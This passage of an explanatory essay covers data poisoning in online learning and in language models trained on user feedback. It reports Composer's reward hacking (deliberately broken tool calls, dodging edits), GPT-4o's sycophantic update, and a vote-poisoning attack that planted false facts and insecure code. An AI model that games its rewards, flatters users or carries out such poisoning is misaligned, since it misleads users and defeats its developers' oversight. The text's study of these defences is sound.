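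One way to soften the trade-off is to run two learners and shift trust between them. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, combined two classifiers of handwritten digits. Both learned from the same stream in batches of 32, but the fast one had a learning rate of 0.1 and the slow one a rate of 0.0001. The combined output for an input x is

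λ · f_fast(x) + (1 − λ) · f_slow(x)

where the weight λ stays between 0.08 and 0.92. The system keeps adjusting λ by gradient descent so that the combination does well on 200 clean validation samples. If the fast classifier gives a label a probability of 0.9 and the slow one gives it 0.2, the combination gives 0.84 when λ is 0.92 and 0.26 when λ is 0.08.

Before the attack, λ was 0.92. When 17% of the incoming data was poison, λ gradually fell to 0.08, so the slow classifier took over and the overall error rose less than it otherwise would have. After the attack, the fast classifier recovered and λ returned to 0.92. Such a system would be responsive in normal times but become cautious during an attack.

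The validation set is the weak point. If it is old, a real change in the world looks like an attack, because the fast classifier's predictions stop matching the outdated labels. The system then switches to the slow classifier even though the fast one is right. If the operator instead uses the latest samples from the stream, an option Collinge and colleagues mention, an attacker can poison those samples so that the system keeps using the fast classifier.

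The slow classifier is also vulnerable to patient attackers, since a low learning rate only delays the effect of a steady share of poison. The experiment tests learning rates rather than holds, but an operator could use the same weighting with one model trained on fresh data and another trained on data that has passed a hold. This would keep a sudden attack away from the second model entirely.

The same paper tests a simpler defence, in which the learner ignores any item whose label it considers less than 10% likely. An attack meant to make the classifier confuse sixes and nines raised the error between those digits from 12% to 25% without the defence, and had no effect with it. But a filter that has learned to treat a payment link as fraud will consider the label "legitimate" very unlikely on the first honest invoices that contain it. It will ignore these invoices and later ones like them,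 so it will never learn that the link no longer indicates fraud. Collinge and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter threshold reduces the learner's ability to follow drift.

### Shorter holds for trusted sources

An operator could let data from trusted contributors, such as employees or customers with a long honest record, skip some or all of the hold. No published test of this idea seems to exist, but it looks attractive under the error model. If trusted contributors supply ten of the 100 items an hour for the fast-moving target (v = 0.05), a learner that uses only their data, with no hold and no poison, has a total error of 0.10, even with the noise from so few items. The best hold with all the data has a total error of 0.185.

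This advantage lasts only while the trusted group stays mostly clean. If poison from within the group shifts the estimate by more than about 0.29, the learner does worse than one that holds everybody's data for four hours. Attackers can get into the group by hijacking trusted accounts, as the bots that voted "not spam" at a large mail provider did with ordinary accounts, or by opening accounts and behaving well until the operator trusts them. The guarantee that a new attack can't reach the model before the hold expires then covers only attackers outside the group. Capping the change that trusted data can make to each release would limit the loss.

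The length of the hold could also depend on the type of report. Spammers benefit from false "not spam" votes, so a mail provider might hold all "not spam" votes for a week but learn from spam reports within the hour. The filter would then block new spam campaigns sooner, but it would also be affected sooner by the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, in which messages labelled as spam teach the filter to block legitimate mail.

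The length of a hold can also depend on how much data the service has collected. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* suggests storing training data until the operator can estimate the false alarm rate with confidence, for example for 24 hours, and only then letting the detector learn from it. A busy service collects enough data sooner, so its holds can be shorter. But if the length depends on volume alone, an attacker can shorten the hold by flooding the service with data, so it also needs a fixed minimum.

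### Emergency updates

Sometimes a new attack does so much damage that waiting for the next release is unreasonable. Meta offers its teams three routes for releasing an update, which show what an operator gives up by hurrying:

| Route | Checks before release | How the update spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Tens of minutes of validation | To 10% of servers for 15 minutes, then to the rest |
| Light | A few minutes of validation | All at once, or in two stages a minute apart |
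| Immediate | Basic sanity checks | In real time, with fast detection of failures and fast rollback |

Complete new versions of a model take the thorough route, but teams can choose a quicker one for partial updates. Meta says the immediate route assumes that failures are rare and do less harm than real-time updates do good. That assumption is reasonable for accidents but less so for attacks, because an attacker can cause failures as often as the route allows and design them so that nothing looks broken. Even a 15-minute trial on a tenth of the servers, which will expose a crash or a sudden loss of accuracy, will miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

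An emergency route also gives attackers a reason to create emergencies. They could hide subtler poison among the reports that the operator is likely to rush through, then launch a conspicuous wave of spam. The safest emergency update therefore takes only hand-checked examples from the waiting data. A temporary rule that blocks the new campaign is safer still, because it doesn't change the model's parameters and the operator can delete it later.

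Emergency measures that stop learning can also help an attacker. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* proposes switching off training when false alarms exceed a limit, which protects the detector from further poison. But an attacker who can push false alarms over that limit can freeze the detector, then change tactics while it cannot learn. Restoring an old version is also risky, because the attacker may already know how to get past it.

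## Language models that learn from their users

A user who reports a message as spam labels that message. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer provides less information, because it rates the answer without showing what a better one would look like. Developers who want a language model to learn from such reactions therefore convert them into numerical scores, called rewards, or into preferences between answers. They then adjust the model's weights (its parameters) to make well-rated answers more likely, release the new version, and collect reactions to it.

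This changes what an attacker can falsify. The attacker controls the prompt and the reaction, but the model writes the text in between.

### From reactions to rewards

Reactions don't have to be votes. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it by reinforcement learning (RL). In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

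0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and suppresses the rest. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had to reject far fewer.

To work out how to change the weights θ, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

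∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

J is the average reward, π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the model responds to a situation s, such as the current state of the code, with the action a, and R is the reward for that action. The expected value E covers the actions of a model with exactly the weights θ, so once a training step has changed the weights, the formula no longer holds for the stored reactions to the earlier model. Researchers call data from the current model on-policy. To get more on-policy data, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people react, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round for Tab.

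### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied this approach to Composer, its model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from users' interactions with the live version.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights.
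4. It runs the updated model through test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses in performance.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that one version of the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Composer's cycle has very large batches, a short update interval and a release check. Jackson and colleagues don't mention a hold or screening for hostile users.

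They train on real users because a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer. They update the model quickly so that the data comes from the current model, or very nearly. Training on an older model's data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. They use large batches because the rewards are noisy even when the data is fresh.

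In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report neither the size of the test nor a margin of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller figures are.

Training would need on-policy data even if users never changed, so this need is separate from the problem of data going out of date. A hold makes on-policy data harder to get than infrequent releases do. With a release every five hours, a three-day hold would leave the training data about 14 versions behind. But in the earlier example of a service with Monday releases, all data that arrives between Monday morning and Thursday evening has passed the three-day hold by Sunday's screening and still comes from the live model.

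The drawback is that the model takes only one training step a week instead of about 34. Taking several steps on the same week's data doesn't solve this, because after the first step the model being trained is no longer the one that produced the data.

It is unclear whether Cursor still uses the five-hour cycle it described. SpaceX has since acquired the company, in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* presents a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI and describes a long reinforcement learning run on problems that take many hours, but does not mention updates from live use.

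Such a cycle would work less well for longer tasks in any case. Composer's users typically reacted within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to leave a model working for hours before they return. If a task takes six hours and Cursor updates the model every five hours, the model will have changed before the user reacts to its work.

### Rewards that the model exploited

Training can also raise the reward in ways the developer never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases.

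The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call effectively scores 0 because Cursor discards the example. Composer therefore began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

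In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write could not count against it. Training therefore encouraged it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both failures came from the rule that turned reactions into rewards. Neither was poisoning, since no outsider falsified anything. Holding the data for review would not have helped, because there was no bad item for reviewers to find, and in the first case a filter created the problem. Discarding data is safe only if the model can't influence what the operator discards. A release check can catch such failures if it measures the affected behaviour, such as how often the model edits code.

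Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That condition is hard to meet, and OpenAI had already released an update that did not meet it.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the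 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI updated this model far less often than Cursor updated Composer. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, and each candidate went through several checks. The faulty version fared as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
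| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the model. A model trained to win votes is likely to win them in a test too, whether or not its answers are good for the people who vote. Cursor's A/B results have a similar limitation because both the results and the training rewards come from users' immediate behaviour. Poisoning would make the test even less reliable, because a group that casts false votes during training could keep casting them during the test.

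OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who enjoys flattery today may a month later regret the decision it encouraged, and a developer who trains on today's votes will never learn of the regret. Waiting can therefore improve honest feedback from chatbot users, as it does with advertisements that people respond to late.

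Recovery was fairly simple because OpenAI updated the model in separate releases. It began releasing the faulty version on Thursday 24 April and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it removed much of the harm without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty model for up to five days. In that time, a model on Cursor's schedule could go through 24 versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

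### False facts from ordinary votes

Attackers can use the same votes deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker with no special access, who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. Most of their experiments use a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which compares the model in training with a fixed reference copy. For a prompt x and an answer y, it calculates

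r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference copy. At the start the two models are identical and r is 0. A thumbs-up pushes r upwards and a thumbs-down pushes it downwards. When r reaches 0.69, the answer has become twice as likely.

A vote can therefore only strengthen or weaken something the model has already written. The attacker has nothing to upvote if the model never makes the false claim, and can't raise the claim's probability if the model always makes it. To get the model to make the claim some of the time, the attacker's prompt asks it to flip a coin and give one answer for heads and another for tails. One of the answers is false, for example that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The attacker upvotes the false answer whenever the model gives it.

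Capable models follow this instruction well. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, so an attacker would need about 465 prompts to collect 200 false answers. The training experiments used a much smaller open model, Zephyr-7B. In the main ones, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. Hillel and colleagues then asked about the same subjects without the coin flip, both as questions with two possible answers and as open questions:

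| Aim of the attack | Attacker's choice, two possible answers | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% of solutions |

The insecure code turned off the check that a program is connected to the genuine server. This is the most worrying result because it appeared when the model wrote code freely. The results for false facts are weaker than they look, since guessing between two answers gives 50%, and a version of the attack that left the target question out of the prompt reached only 51% for the fictional animal. On open questions, the model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it repeated the false claim 16% of the time.

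Hillel and colleagues also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They call the effects comparable, but they report much smaller figures of 11% for two-answer questions and 5% for open ones.

None of the attacks much changed scores on a short test of general knowledge, so every poisoned model would have passed a release check that measured only general ability.

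Collecting votes and training on them periodically did not stop this attack. The attacker cast every vote before training began and never saw an updated model, so a longer update interval would not have hindered the attack. A large amount of honest data didn't help much either. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean votes don't counteract the poison because they concern other things. A vote on a recipe does not correct what a model says about share prices, whereas every honest item in a running average pulls the estimate back towards the truth.

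The number of examples in each training step also matters. The model learned from 33 examples at a time, so 10,100 examples took about 300 steps, even though the dataset was complete before training. Extra clean data added steps without removing the poisoned ones. A single step on the average of all 10,100 examples would weaken the poison, but mostly by slowing all learning, as averaging did for the running estimate.

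Hillel and colleagues did not test a filter, but their attack looks easy to screen for. Its prompts resemble one another and dictate the possible answers, so an operator could find them by comparing the items in a batch. The operator could also ignore votes on any answer that the prompt spelled out, and limiting votes per account would help too. Feedback from behaviour may be harder to screen. An attacker could open a throwaway project in a code editor, ask for insecure code and keep it, which would look much like the behaviour of a careless but honest programmer.

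### Votes that only choose between versions

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, propose a way to learn from users that greatly limits what a single vote can do. Their method, BBoxER, doesn't calculate a gradient from anybody's conversation. In its simplest form, it works in rounds:

1. An algorithm makes a random change to a small part of the model.
2. Users compare the changed version with the best one so far, and each casts one vote.
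3. The version with the majority wins. The algorithm receives only that result and uses it to choose the next change.

The coin-flip trick fails here because the text of a conversation never influences the weights. An attacker can vote for one of the two versions but can't determine what either contains.

Labiad and colleagues also bound the chance that false votes alter the final model. Let s be the number of votes in each round, m the number that the attacker can falsify in each round, and b the number of rounds. According to their theorem, the probability that the attack changes the final model is at most

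b · (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

The attacker can overturn a round only if the honest result is within m votes of a tie. That leaves 2m + 1 possible vote counts. The proof multiplies this number by the highest probability any single count can have, and by the number of rounds.

The published constant is too small by a factor of two. The proof takes 1/√(2πs) as the highest probability of a single count, but the true value is about 2/√(2πs). If 100 users vote at random, for example, the chance of a 50–50 split is 8.0%, whereas the proof assumes at most 4.0%. The corrected bound is

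2b · (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

Suppose a service collects a million votes a week and an attacker falsifies ten of them. The square root in the bound is about 2,507, so the bound for one round is 2 × 21 / 2,507, or 1.7%. It grows to 17% over ten weekly rounds and 87% over a year, so the guarantee becomes weak within a year against an attacker who controls one vote in 100,000.

Fewer and larger rounds improve it. The next table keeps the totals for the year fixed at 52 million votes, 520 of them false:

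| Rounds per year | Votes per round | False votes per round | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 million | 10 | 87% |
| 12 | 4.3 million | 43 | 40% |
| 4 | 13 million | 130 | 23% |

For this kind of learner, larger batches and a longer update interval therefore strengthen the guarantee even if the attacker sends just as much poison. But in each round the model learns only which of two versions more people prefer. In one experiment, 150 comparisons raised a small model's score on school maths problems from 80.0% to 82.9%, and 300 raised it to 83.6%. At one comparison a week, 150 would take almost three years.

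That experiment compared versions by their accuracy on 7,473 maths problems, without human voters. The theorem does not protect it, because a single falsified result per round puts the bound above 100%, even with the published constant. With 150 rounds, the corrected bound falls below 10% only if each round has about 13 million votes.

The bound overstates the danger in one respect, because it counts any change to the final model as a success for the attacker. False votes can reverse only close results, so the version that wins a reversed round had nearly as much honest support as the one it beat. But the theorem covers only dishonest votes. If most honest users prefer a flattering version, that version wins the comparison.
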